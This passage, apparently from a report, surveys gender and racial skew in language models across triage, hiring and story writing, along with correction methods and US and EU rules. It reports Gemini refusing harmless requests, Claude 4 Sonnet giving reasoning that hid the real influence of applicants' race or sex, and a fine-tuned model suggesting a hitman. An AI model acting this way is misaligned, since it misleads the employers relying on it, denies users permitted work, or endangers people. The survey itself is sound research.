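The base rate of a condition is how common it is in a group. Even a correct base rate can lead to a bad decision. Suppose 80 young women and 20 young men in a city have the symptoms in Wong's test. Ten people in each group have a tumor, and the other 70 women and 10 men have IIH.

The chance of a tumor is then 12.5% for a woman and 50% for a man. A program that sends patients to the emergency room only when the chance is at least 25% would send all the men and none of the women. It would send ten men with tumors but make ten women with tumors wait. The other 70 women would also wait, although IIH can cause permanent vision loss. The program's figures are all correct, but triage depends on whether a patient might have anything that can't wait, which the most likely diagnosis does not settle.

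ChatGPT's résumés make women younger than men across 54 occupations. The census data don't justify this, so the model seems to have learned a false pattern from its training text. More accurate figures could in principle correct that error, but they would not help with triage. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) really is more common in young women, and a model that ignored this would make worse diagnoses. In triage, the link between the diagnosis and the urgency has to change.

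The two errors also need different audits. Comparing a model's output with official statistics would reveal the false ages but could easily miss the triage error, because the output of a model that diagnoses IIH mostly in young women matches those statistics.

The reasoning models in Docking's study usually identified the sex that is the majority for each condition, but they exaggerated the size of that majority. How to judge a lower salary figure for a woman depends on the purpose of the question. American men earn more than women in the same occupation, so the lower figure could accurately forecast what employers will pay her, but offering her that figure would continue the pay gap. Keita's team asked models for an estimate and Gerszberg's team asked for an offer, and in both studies most models gave women lower figures.

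### Evidence from real applicants and patients

All the hiring and medical results above come from simulations, and none shows harm to an actual applicant or patient. No employer acted on the models' scores. The Boston cases came from real patients, but the models rated them years after their treatment, and Young and Matthews warn that their figures are not estimates of clinical harm. Docking and colleagues did not test whether their invented patients would affect anyone's care. Wong did not compare the models with doctors, so the study can't show which emergency rate was more accurate. In practice, a nurse might overrule a bad recommendation, or a recruiter might never see the applicants a program ranked low.

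Guilbeault's team measured an effect on people, though a language model did not cause it. They asked 459 Americans to find pictures of various occupations on Google and then estimate the average age of people in those jobs. Participants who had picked a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who had picked one of a man. Online images can evidently influence beliefs about who does a job, but the experiment did not involve real hiring.

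Job applicants are suing Workday, whose software many large companies use to screen applications. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face claims that its software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers, Gao and colleagues report. The claims concern applicants for jobs at other companies, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One plaintiff says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). The ruling allows the claims to proceed but does not establish that they are true, and none of the experiments above tested Workday's software. Proving harm would require records of who applied, what the software recommended and whom the employers interviewed.

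## Why a model cannot correct the skew on its own

Philip Resnik of the University of Maryland makes the strongest argument that language models can't shed their skew. In a 2025 position paper in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, he argues that harmful bias follows from what a language model is, so later repairs can have only limited effect. Experiments support part of this argument, but they also show that models can correct a great deal of the skew once someone specifies a target.

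### The argument from nurses

Resnik starts from the definition of a language model as a probability distribution over strings of words. The more closely this distribution matches that of human-written text, the better the model. To match it closely, the model has to capture much of what shapes the text, including grammar, everyday physics and people's beliefs about each other. Some of those beliefs are stereotypes, and Resnik argues that a model cannot distinguish them from the rest.

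He illustrates this with three statements about nurses, all of them statistically true in the United States today.

| Statement | Why it is true | Acceptable to act on? |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses work in healthcare | By definition | Yes |
| Nurses tend to wear blue at work | By circumstance | Yes |
| Nurses tend to wear dresses to formal events | By circumstance | Often not |

A program that learns only which words go together receives patterns that come from a word's meaning in the same form as patterns that come from demographics. In text, "nurse" appears more often near "hospital" than near "theater" because of what the word means, and more often near "she" than near "he" because of who currently does the job. Many people treat the two differently. Guessing that someone in scrubs is a nurse does no harm, but many people would object to a party guest who took the women for nurses sooner than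 the men, even if statistics supported the guess.

In Resnik's view, training on human feedback doesn't solve the problem. Resnik compares it to squeezing a balloon, which only bulges somewhere else. Developers choose the raters and write their instructions, so the training replaces the biases of a vast number of writers with those of a much smaller group. Norms also change. Wearing glasses, for example, carried a stigma during the Great Depression. The training deliberately keeps the model close to its starting point, because straying too far would damage the abilities that make it useful. Nobody can see clearly what the training has changed inside the model. Resnik cites a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write malicious code. When a user complained about their husband, one of these models suggested hiring a hitman.

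The point about staying close to the starting model is weaker than it sounds, because post-training still tripled the odds of a female worker in Olmo 3. The ranking of jobs survived post-training, which fits his argument better.

### Concessions and replies

Resnik concedes that a model can describe the difference between the statements about nurses, and that it may give less biased or even unbiased answers to a direct request. He doesn't accept this as evidence that the problem is gone, because a model's answers need not reflect what it has learned underneath. He repeatedly cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models described African Americans in positive terms but still showed prejudice based on dialect.

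Resnik also admits that he has no proof that models lack the distinction. The Canadian blogger Stephen Downes is not convinced that they lack it, and there is good reason for doubt, because a corpus contains far more than the words that appear near "nurse". People often write about male nurses, but hardly ever about nurses who have nothing to do with healthcare. Female doctors write about patients who mistake them for nurses. A model could learn from such text which facts about nurses are part of the definition and which are assumptions that people resent. Only experiments can show whether models do learn this, and Resnik rules out tests that merely ask a model to make the distinction.

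Early readers raised other objections. One asked for evidence of harm. Resnik found surprisingly few systematic studies of real-world harm, and nearly all the research, like the résumé and triage tests, consists of simulations. But he replies that signs of possible harm are enough to delay a new drug. Another objection was that people are biased too. He answers that society has long experience of countering human bias but little of countering a model's, and that engineers can change a model's design. He accepts that his conclusion depends on assumptions, including that the corpus is huge and that nobody has systematically selected it. Olmo 3's corpus, which is filtered and partly synthetic, already departs slightly from this description, though its developers did not design it to reduce bias.

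The general claim that a model "cannot correct" its skew can mean several things, which need separate tests:

- The training text does not reveal the real figures.
- The real figures do not settle what a model should write.
- A model that has the right figure does not write accordingly.

### Whether text reveals the real figures

Suppose that a share *p* of doctors are men, and that people write about each male doctor *k* times as often as about each female doctor. Men's share of the doctors in text is then

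s = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

A corpus in which 70% of the doctors are men is compatible with very different workforces.

| Men among real doctors (*p*) | Mentions of each man relative to each woman (*k*) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.33 |
| 60% | 1.56 |
| 70% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.26 |

Every row produces the same 70%, so a model cannot tell the rows apart by counting. A larger corpus would only make the estimate of that 70% more precise.

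But a corpus also contains published statistics. According to the AAMC, men were 60.8% of active US physicians in 2025. With *p* fixed at that value, the equation's only solution is *k* = 1.50, which is the size of the reporting bias. A model that has learned the published share therefore has information it couldn't get from the pronouns alone.

Learning the gender split among doctors does not change what a model writes in other contexts. Training rewards the model both for completing an AAMC report with the right percentage and for giving "he" a probability of 70% after "The doctor said that". Because the two predictions belong to different contexts, training does not force the model to make them consistent.

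Models recall such figures only roughly. In the opinion-survey test described earlier, Jang and colleagues found an average error of 0.22 in GPT-4o's direct estimates of public opinion, meaning that 22% of the answers would have to move to another option to match the real survey. On the 25 questions it estimated worst, the average error was 0.34, still lower than the 0.49 it got when answering as 100 different people. Women's share of a common occupation is probably easier to recall, because many web pages repeat it. Other figures are missing altogether, such as census data on age by sex within a single occupation.

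The claim therefore holds for bare word counts and unpublished facts, but not for doctors, nurses and most of the other occupations in these studies.

### What the figures do not settle

Knowing the correct figure doesn't settle whether a story about a doctor should follow it. Commenters on *Stochastic parrots extended*, a 2024 Language Log post about Resnik's paper, argued about a similar question of how statistics should guide conduct. Philip Taylor imagined a party attended only by surgeons and nurses, and quoted British figures showing that women are 91% of nurses and midwives and that men outnumber women by about eight to one among consultant surgeons. If equal numbers of each came, about 89% of the women would be nurses. Taylor saw nothing wrong with assuming that a woman there was probably a nurse.

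Resnik agreed that this was a subtler case than declaring a particular woman to be a nurse, and replied with the example of a bank. Suppose that members of some group default on loans more often. A bank that refuses an applicant solely for belonging to the group relies on

P(default | group)

when it could use

P(default | group, income, savings, past loans)

Resnik did not name the other properties. The bank treats membership of the group as the only thing that matters about the applicant. Resnik said that he had not finished thinking this through. His reply explains what is wrong with ignoring evidence, but not why many people would still object to using membership if it improved the forecast after the bank had considered everything else. Probability theory gives no reason for that objection. Another reader, Jarek Weckwerth, asked why generalizing is acceptable for some groups and not for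 others, and thought that nobody could learn such taboos from data alone.

An early experiment at Anthropic shows how much correcting the skew depends on the standard someone chooses. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) had models fill in a missing pronoun in sentences about 60 occupations. In one sentence, a nurse tells a patient that his, her or their shift is about to end. The researchers then correlated the probability of a female pronoun with women's share of each job in US Bureau of Labor Statistics data. The results below are for the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters.

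| Instruction | Correlation with women's share of the job |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.6 |
| Avoid stereotypes, and first consider how | about 0 |
| Use female pronouns with a stated probability, taken from BLS data | close to 1 |

When told to avoid stereotypes, the model mostly used "their". Ganguli and colleagues take no position on which result is better, because that depends on the context. The same model could meet either standard, but only after a person chose one.

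A vague standard can produce very different results. In another test, the model advised a law professor on whether to admit a student to a class, and the researchers changed only the student's race. Each time, they gave it the same instruction to be fair and ignore race. After 50 steps of feedback training, the largest model was 15 points less likely to admit Black students than White students with the same record. The gap had closed after about 600 steps, and after 1,000 steps the model was 10 points more likely to admit Black students.

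Ganguli and colleagues never defined bias for the models. They suggest that the models learned the concept from text, which contains people's objections to stereotypes as well as the stereotypes themselves. If so, a corpus would give a model some basis for telling the two apart. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) disputes such optimism. It combined behavioral tests with analysis of models' internal states, and concludes that models are not morally sensitive and cannot use outside feedback effectively when correcting themselves. The disagreement is partly about the word "innate", since the models in Ganguli's study also needed an instruction before they changed much.

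Even when a model does the correcting, researchers choose the standard. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* used models' explanations of their own bias to reduce it in the stories they wrote. The method helped more with ethnicity, where the gaps exceeded 10%, than with gender, which was already nearly balanced. The paper defined success as an equal number of men and women in each occupation, so 12 women and 12 men would be a perfect result even for a job in which 95% of real workers are men.

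Even so, facts do not determine what to write. This is true for human writers too. A novelist who knows the AAMC's figures still has to decide who the doctor in the next chapter will be.

### Having a figure and writing accordingly

Even when a person chooses a target and puts it in the prompt, the model may not meet it. In the 70/30 test described earlier, GPT-4o described the split correctly but failed to produce it. Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking for one answer at a time, including warning the model about its bias, showing it examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning and giving it a procedure for drawing at random. The average distance from the requested shares never fell below 0.43. The random procedure failed because it needed a random number, and the model kept choosing the same few numbers.

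GPT-4o did far better when it wrote a list of answers in a single response, with the average distance falling to 0.03. But the lists weren't random either. They came out in almost the same order every time, and for a fair coin the model tended to alternate between heads and tails. It was matching the distribution's proportions instead of sampling from it. So a writer who asks for 20 doctors in one request may get a balanced group, even though 20 writers who each ask for one doctor may all get a man.

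The team repeated the test with newer models. A distance of 0 means a perfect match. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50 on the coin, and one that always picks the more likely option scores 0.30 on the 70/30 split.

| Model | Fair coin | 70/30 split | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
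| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

All five models did at least somewhat better than GPT-4o, which averaged 0.52, and GPT-5.4 did much better. None of the five was reliable across the five tasks. But when the models wrote lists of 20, every model came within 0.05 of the target on every task.

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found a similar contrast with a wider range of distributions. Ten of 11 models failed every test when they had to produce each number without seeing the previous ones. Models also varied too little when the numbers had to appear in ordinary text, which is the same problem as making every electrician a man. When the prompt required heights with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, the heights they wrote had a standard deviation of roughly 1 to 6.

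#### Why post-training makes this worse

Earlier comparisons of base models with assistants often used different prompts for each, so it was unclear whether the prompts or the training caused the results. Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model's parameters. They subtracted the parameters of the OLMo 2 base model from those of the version trained on example answers, then added varying amounts of the difference to the base model. The average distance from the requested shares was 0.236 with none of the difference added, 0.317 with all of it, and 0.410 with 125% of it. This is good evidence that post-training itself weakens the ability to follow a stated distribution.

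Ganguli's largest model could match the BLS figures in 2023 partly because it had received only 50 steps of feedback training. With more steps, models tended to put all the probability on either male or female pronouns. The researchers also measured the probabilities directly, so the model didn't have to pick a pronoun.

#### Training a model to follow the figure

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether further training could correct the fault. They asked a small Qwen model to toss a coin that should land on heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8%, though it could usually describe such distributions correctly. The best method without further training removed only 19% of the error, and larger models without further training did no better on unfamiliar kinds of distribution.

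Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each answer separately, but no single coin toss is right or wrong. Scoring a whole group of answers doesn't work either in the common method they used, which compares each answer's score with the group average. If every answer gets the group's score, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Arabi and colleagues instead reward an answer according to how rare it is among the others:

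A = 2 (q − f)

Here *q* is the answer's target share and *f* is its share among the other answers in the group. Suppose the target is 60% male doctors, and a model's ten answers describe nine men and one woman. For each man, eight of the other nine doctors are men, so the reward is 2 × (0.60 − 0.89), or −0.58. For the woman, none of the other nine is a woman, so the reward is 2 × (0.40 − 0), or +0.80. Training then makes women more likely, and this effect weakens as the shares approach the target.

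After one to three hours of training on a graphics processor, the probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still eight times the target. The model also improved on opinion surveys and on kinds of distribution it had not seen in training, and it largely kept its other abilities. Arabi and colleagues did not test stories about workers, but their result shows that the failure comes from how developers train assistants and that a different reward can reduce it.

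### Rejecting a stereotype and still using it

Models can also state a principle and then break it. By early 2024, GPT-4 did well on standard tests of explicit bias, which ask about stereotypes openly. On questions with too little information to answer, such as which of two unemployed people had not worked hard enough, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted a psychological test of implicit bias, which measures associations indirectly. They gave models a shuffled list of words connected with home or work and asked them to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score is

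share of home words given to Julia + share of work words given to Ben − 1

If Julia gets all seven home words and Ben all seven work words, the score is 1. If Julia gets three of the home words and Ben six of the work words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. A score of zero means no association. Across eight models, the researchers found significant associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one typical answer, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

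The associations also appeared in decisions. GPT-4 overwhelmingly rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people. But when it had to divide two workshops between Ben and Julia, it tended to give Ben the one on management and Julia the one on weddings. It was less biased when it judged one person at a time, and agreed in 91% of cases that a female student should study science. As in the Indian hiring test, the forced choice between two people probably exaggerates the associations. The word "black" also has unpleasant meanings unrelated to race.

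When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, it mostly found none. *Could you be wrong* (2025), however, reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias when asked how its word associations might be wrong. This shows that a model can recognize the pattern, but the question invites criticism of any answer. A better test would mix biased and unbiased lists of associations and check whether the model criticizes only the biased ones.

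#### Reasoning before answering

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test with and without extended reasoning. They tested 15 stereotypes, each 50 times per model.

| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
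| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because it compares the same model with and without reasoning. The OpenAI comparison uses two different models, and for Llama the researchers could only ask for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. Reasoning had the largest effect on the association between race and guilt and almost none on words for skin tone. Apsel and Jones suggest that the stereotype is harder to spot in words like "dark" and "light" because they have many other meanings.

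They then tried words that have nothing to do with social groups. "Cause" is neutral, but people often use it with unpleasant words, as in "cause damage", while "restore" usually goes with pleasant ones. Reasoning did not reduce these associations. So some models suppressed the associations that people object to and kept the harmless ones. This is close to the distinction Resnik says a language model can't make. He could answer that the test measures only behavior, and that the associations are still there when reasoning is off. Even so, the models must have learned some basis for treating the two kinds of association differently, most likely in post-training.

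Reasoning did not help with the invented patients and emergency cases described earlier. Those tasks involve real differences between groups, so reasoning about a patient's sex or race may lead a model to give it more weight, whereas a word test offers no reason to do so.

### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that telling a model not to discriminate when it screens job applicants works in simple tests but fails in more realistic ones. They gave models real résumés from information technology, changed the names to suggest a different race or sex, and asked whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In the simple tests, where the prompts contained little other information, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

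The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Adding details about Meta widened Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and White applicants from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6% to 9%. Asking these three models to give their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap in any of the tests was 12%.

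Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Removing the company's language about diversity, the obvious possible cause, made little difference. A model that simply reproduced old stereotypes about technical jobs would have favored White men, so the inherited skew can't be the whole explanation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can even form new social biases while making decisions, which balancing the training text would not prevent.

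The models' explanations did not reveal the skew. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the applicant's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned either. An employer would have seen only ordinary comments about qualifications.

#### Editing the model's internal numbers

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads a text. Using a separate set of invented scenarios, they averaged the activations for men and for women. The difference between the averages gives a direction for gender, and each new text has a position along it. They moved every text to the midpoint:

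v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Here *v* is the list of activations, *u* is the direction, *v·u* is the text's position along that direction and *b* is the midpoint. If texts about men average 3 and texts about women average 1, every résumé ends up at 2. The researchers did the same for race.

The gaps fell below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%. The method also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership of a university's alumni group. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by less than half a point for two of the four models and by 3.7 points for the worst-affected model. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, which most customers of commercial systems don't have.

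This weakens Resnik's case that correction can only work from outside the model. But the edit does not distinguish acceptable uses of gender from unacceptable ones. Karvonen and Marks made that judgment themselves when they decided that gender should not affect an interview. In a medical program, the same edit could hide that a patient belongs to the group most at risk of a disease.

### How much of "cannot correct" survives

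Text hides the real demographic figures only where nobody has published them. The output of assistants tested up to 2026 largely does not follow the figures, but this reflects their training and is not a permanent limit. Developers can change the reward used in training, and a user can have the model list its probabilities and let an ordinary program draw from them.

Facts do not settle what a model should write, which is why this section says a model cannot correct the skew "on its own". In every successful correction here, a person supplied the standard, whether as a percentage in a prompt, a target in a reward or a decision that race should not count. Resnik is right that predicting text does not supply a standard, but he has not shown that a model must fail to meet one it has been given.

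## The Gemini image generator and the dispute over what to correct towards

Developers who correct a demographic skew have to decide what the output should look like instead, and a target that suits one request can be wrong for another. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot drew Black Vikings and Black soldiers in Nazi uniform because Google had tuned it to show a range of people. The episode later became an argument for new US rules on the AI systems the government buys.

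### What went wrong in February 2024

Google added image generation to Gemini at the beginning of February 2024, and its pictures went viral within three weeks. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over its pictures of Vikings and Nazi soldiers, and over its apparent refusal to draw White people. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people on Thursday, February 22, and explained itself the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

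In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, attributed the problem to two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnic group. But it had not accounted for requests that clearly should not produce a range. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

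Raghavan promised that Google would test the feature extensively before turning it back on. Google restored the ability to generate pictures of people in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying customers.

### Why one rule for every request fails

Raghavan did not say what the tuning consisted of. Google may have trained the model further, or its software may have added words to each request before passing it to the image model. Adding "people of various ethnic backgrounds" to a request for dog walkers would fill in a detail the user had left open, but adding it to a request for Vikings would contradict what the user had asked for. The image model receives the request as a single text, so it cannot distinguish the user's words from the added ones.

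A small calculation shows how much damage such a rule can do. Suppose that a share *P* of the pictures should show some group, given the context. The rule draws a fraction λ of all pictures evenly from *k* groups, whatever the request. The group's share of the output is then

q = (1 − λ) P + λ / k

In an example with λ = 0.5 and four groups, 70% of a town's dog walkers belong to one group and 10% to each of the other three. The rule changes these shares to 47.5% and 17.5%, and every picture still shows a plausible dog walker. The Founding Fathers were all White, so *P* should be 100% for that group, but the rule lowers it to 62.5%. All four pictures in a set would then be accurate only about 15% of the time.

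A preference that multiplies the odds, which could explain some of the extra women in stories, would do much less harm here. If a model gives a Black Founding Father odds of 1 to 999, multiplying them by four raises the probability only from 0.1% to about 0.4%. Gemini's pictures therefore look more like the result of an added instruction or a quota than of a mild preference, though only Google could confirm this.

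A better rule would vary the people in an image only as far as the context leaves open who they are. The Founding Fathers were particular people, and every pope has been a man. A surgeon in an American hospital in the 1950s was very probably a man, and a surgeon today could easily be a woman. Because context narrows the possibilities by degrees, the generator would need to make an estimate for each request, and a list of historical exceptions would not solve the problem.

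Philip Resnik, who compared such repairs to squeezing a balloon, also calls them "whack-a-mole" in a University of Maryland interview, *To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems ‘Whack-a-Mole’-Style, UMD Researcher Says* (2025), which mentions the Founding Fathers pictures. He would prefer learning methods that give meaning and factuality a special status from the start. Gemini is a good example of a repair that caused new errors, but weaker evidence that repairs must do so, because the tuning ignored information in the request that Google could have used.

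### Correcting the training text

Developers can also change the text before a model learns from it. The simplest method swaps gendered words, so "The surgeon said that he would call his wife" becomes "The surgeon said that she would call her husband". The program needs a list of word pairs and some grammatical rules, because "her" corresponds to "his" in "her husband" but to "him" in "I called her".

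Swapping pronouns can produce an even split or match the real workforce. In the invented corpus from the first section, 1,000 sentences about doctors contain 700 with "he" and 300 with "she". Swapping the pronoun in 200 of the 700 gives an even split. Swapping only 92 leaves 608 with "he", which matches men's 60.8% share of active US physicians in 2025. Adding a swapped copy of every sentence, as Trhlik's team did with its small corpus, also gives an even split, but it does so for every role, including those only men hold, such as pope.

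A sentence from a 1968 medical abstract shows another way swapping goes wrong. It weighs a surgeon's unwillingness to spend most of "his" time performing abortions against the freedom for women to have them. Swapping makes the surgeon a woman, as intended, but also gives men the freedom to have abortions.

#### Neutral pronouns for doctors, unchanged pronouns for patients

Schaefer and Roberts (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, avoid this error by changing only pronouns that refer to someone in an occupation. Their version of the 1968 sentence has the surgeon spending most of "their" time on abortions and keeps the references to women. They also keep every patient's pronoun, because a patient's sex can matter medically.

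Their program uses a large Llama model to find the person or thing that each pronoun refers to and sort that reference into one of six categories: patient or trial participant, named individual, occupation, author of the abstract, animal, or other. It then uses a dictionary to replace the pronouns in the occupation category with forms of "they". In a test on 250 pronouns, the published accuracy figures imply that the model put 95 in the occupation category, 94 of them correctly, and missed three others that belonged there.

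Schaefer and Roberts applied the program to 379,000 abstracts from 1965 to 1980, and it changed only 1,400 of them, or 0.4%. They then trained one copy of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, on the original abstracts and another on the edited ones. They tested both models on 50 later sentences, ten for each of five job titles, with the pronoun hidden. Each model chose between "he", "she" and "they", or their other forms.

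| Model | Chose "they" |
|---|---|
| BERT without further training | 40% |
| PubMedBERT, trained on unedited abstracts from all periods | 20% |
| BERT trained on the original 1965–1980 abstracts | 4% |
| BERT trained on the edited 1965–1980 abstracts | 70% |

The last two models differ only in the 1,400 edited abstracts, so the edits almost certainly caused the gap. Such a small number of edits could have a large effect because the test covered exactly the kind of sentence the program had changed.

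The edited model chose "they" for every physician and surgeon, but for only 70% of doctors, 60% of practitioners and 30% of nurses. These figures average 72%, slightly more than the published total. Schaefer and Roberts note that physicians appeared most often in the edited abstracts and nurses least often. Frequency may not fully explain the results, because practitioners appeared 68 times and nurses 64. BERT may already have linked "nurse" strongly with "she". The difference between practitioners and nurses could also be chance, as there were ten sentences per job.

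The study did not test whether the edited model still handles patients' sex correctly or gives better medical answers. Neutral pronouns can also remove information that a text needs. Schaefer and Roberts quote an abstract about the relationship between "a female surgeon and her partner". A rule based on occupation alone would replace "her" with a neutral pronoun because it refers to a surgeon, even though the sentence is about difficulties that women in surgery face.

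Editing the training text and tuning the output both depend on recognizing when someone's sex or ethnicity matters. Someone editing the text can read the whole passage but can't know what users will later ask for. Software that adjusts the output can use the user's request, but Google's tuning failed to take it into account.

### What a story about a surgeon should show

Facts alone do not determine what a model should do with an open-ended request, so people disagree about it. Suppose 100 people each ask for a story about a surgeon. Women were 18% of US surgeons in the Census data that Menz and colleagues used.

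| Target | Surgeons in the 100 stories |
|---|---|
| Match the workforce | 18 women and 82 men |
| Show an even split | 50 women and 50 men |
| Ask the user | Whatever each user chooses |
| Leave the person unspecified | 100 surgeons of no stated sex |
| Follow the context | Undecided, because the request gives no clue |

The best reason for matching the workforce is that people form beliefs from what they read and see, as the experiment by Guilbeault's team showed with pictures from Google. Output that matches official figures should mislead people less, and outsiders can check it. Schaefer and Roberts describe a related approach by Agmon, Singer and Radinsky, whose TeDi-BERT adjusts old clinical trial abstracts to fit present gender shares. One difficulty, as with doctors, is choosing which surgeons to count. A single story about a female surgeon also doesn't describe the country's other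 surgeons.

Supporters of an even split can reply that the workforce partly reflects old barriers. Schaefer and Roberts cite research suggesting that assuming a profession is male discourages women from joining it, which keeps it male. A child who reads ten stories about surgeons has a 14% chance of meeting no female surgeon if the stories match the workforce, and a 0.1% chance if they follow an even split. Researchers more often adopt an even split than argue for it, as in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*. An even split by ethnicity is hard to define, because each group's share depends on how many groups one lists.

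Asking the user helps because the user knows what the story is for. A teacher who wants to encourage girls and a novelist writing about sexism in hospitals need different surgeons. The US executive order of July 2025 partly supports this approach, since it allows a model to express partisan or ideological judgments when a user prompts them. But few people want to answer a list of questions before getting a bedtime story. A model could instead leave the surgeon's sex unstated, as Schaefer and Roberts do with "they", or let the surgeon tell the story in the first person. Readers may still imagine a man, much as Finkley and colleagues suspect that neutral language can hide a male default.

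Raghavan's answer is to follow the context. A request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" should produce one, a historical request should produce accurate people, and an open request may produce a range. Ganguli and colleagues take a similar view. Following the context is the only one of these targets that handles both the Vikings and the dog walkers well. A surgeon in Boston in 1890 would then nearly always be a man, and one returning from maternity leave would be a woman. But "write a story about a surgeon" gives no such context, so the model still needs a default, and Raghavan's "range" could mean 18% women or 50%.

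The purpose of the output can settle some of these cases. If a hospital asks for 1,000 invented surgeons to test a staffing plan, their demographics should match those of real surgeons, because the hospital will draw conclusions from them. Nobody draws such conclusions from one short story, so the case for matching labor statistics is much weaker there. The hardest cases are in between, such as the pictures in a school textbook, which both inform and encourage children.

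### What the US government asks of its suppliers

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. The order objects that a major AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It also objects to "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which it lists under diversity, equity and inclusion.

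The order covers only the language models that federal agencies buy, and it sets two principles for them. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy first and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Neither principle sets a target for the surgeon story, because the story is not a factual question and the order does not mention labor statistics. A rule that half of all surgeons must be women might break the second principle if it were hidden, but might not if it were openly documented, because the order lets suppliers meet the transparency requirement by disclosing their instructions to the model, their specifications or their test results.

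Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into instructions for agencies on December 11, 2025. The memo from the White House budget office requires terms on both principles in new contracts and told agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. Suppliers must provide at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
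- a summary of the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency may also ask for more, including the results of the supplier's own bias tests. The memo doesn't set a passing score or specify a reference distribution. It lets agencies decide whether to apply its requirements to image generators, although the order's first example involved one.

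Critics disagree about what is wrong with this approach. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that suppliers evaluate themselves and that existing contracts receive little scrutiny. Brookings, a Washington research institute, contrasted the order with President Biden's earlier one, in which he warned that AI could worsen existing inequities and discrimination.

#### How the US rules stand in late 2026

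The order and the memo both remain in force, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies differ in how strictly they apply the principles. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its contracting staff a letter about them in May. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of October 20 calls compliance mandatory and supplies standard contract language that buyers can adapt.

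The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages shared contracts for much of the government, instead tightened its proposed requirement. Its March 2026 draft asked suppliers to make commercial efforts to follow the "unbiased AI principles", and its June draft dropped that qualification, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had serious objections to the revised draft, including to the principles.

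The final clause mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately, and must report within seven days any major change that materially increases bias. The government keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to stop using a model at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, but the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that formal rulemaking still has to follow, so the wording could change again.

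### What the European Union asks of developers

The US order mainly addresses deliberate corrections, while the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act addresses bias that a system picks up from its data. Article 10 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Writing stories about surgeons is not a high-risk use, but screening job applicants and triaging emergency patients are.

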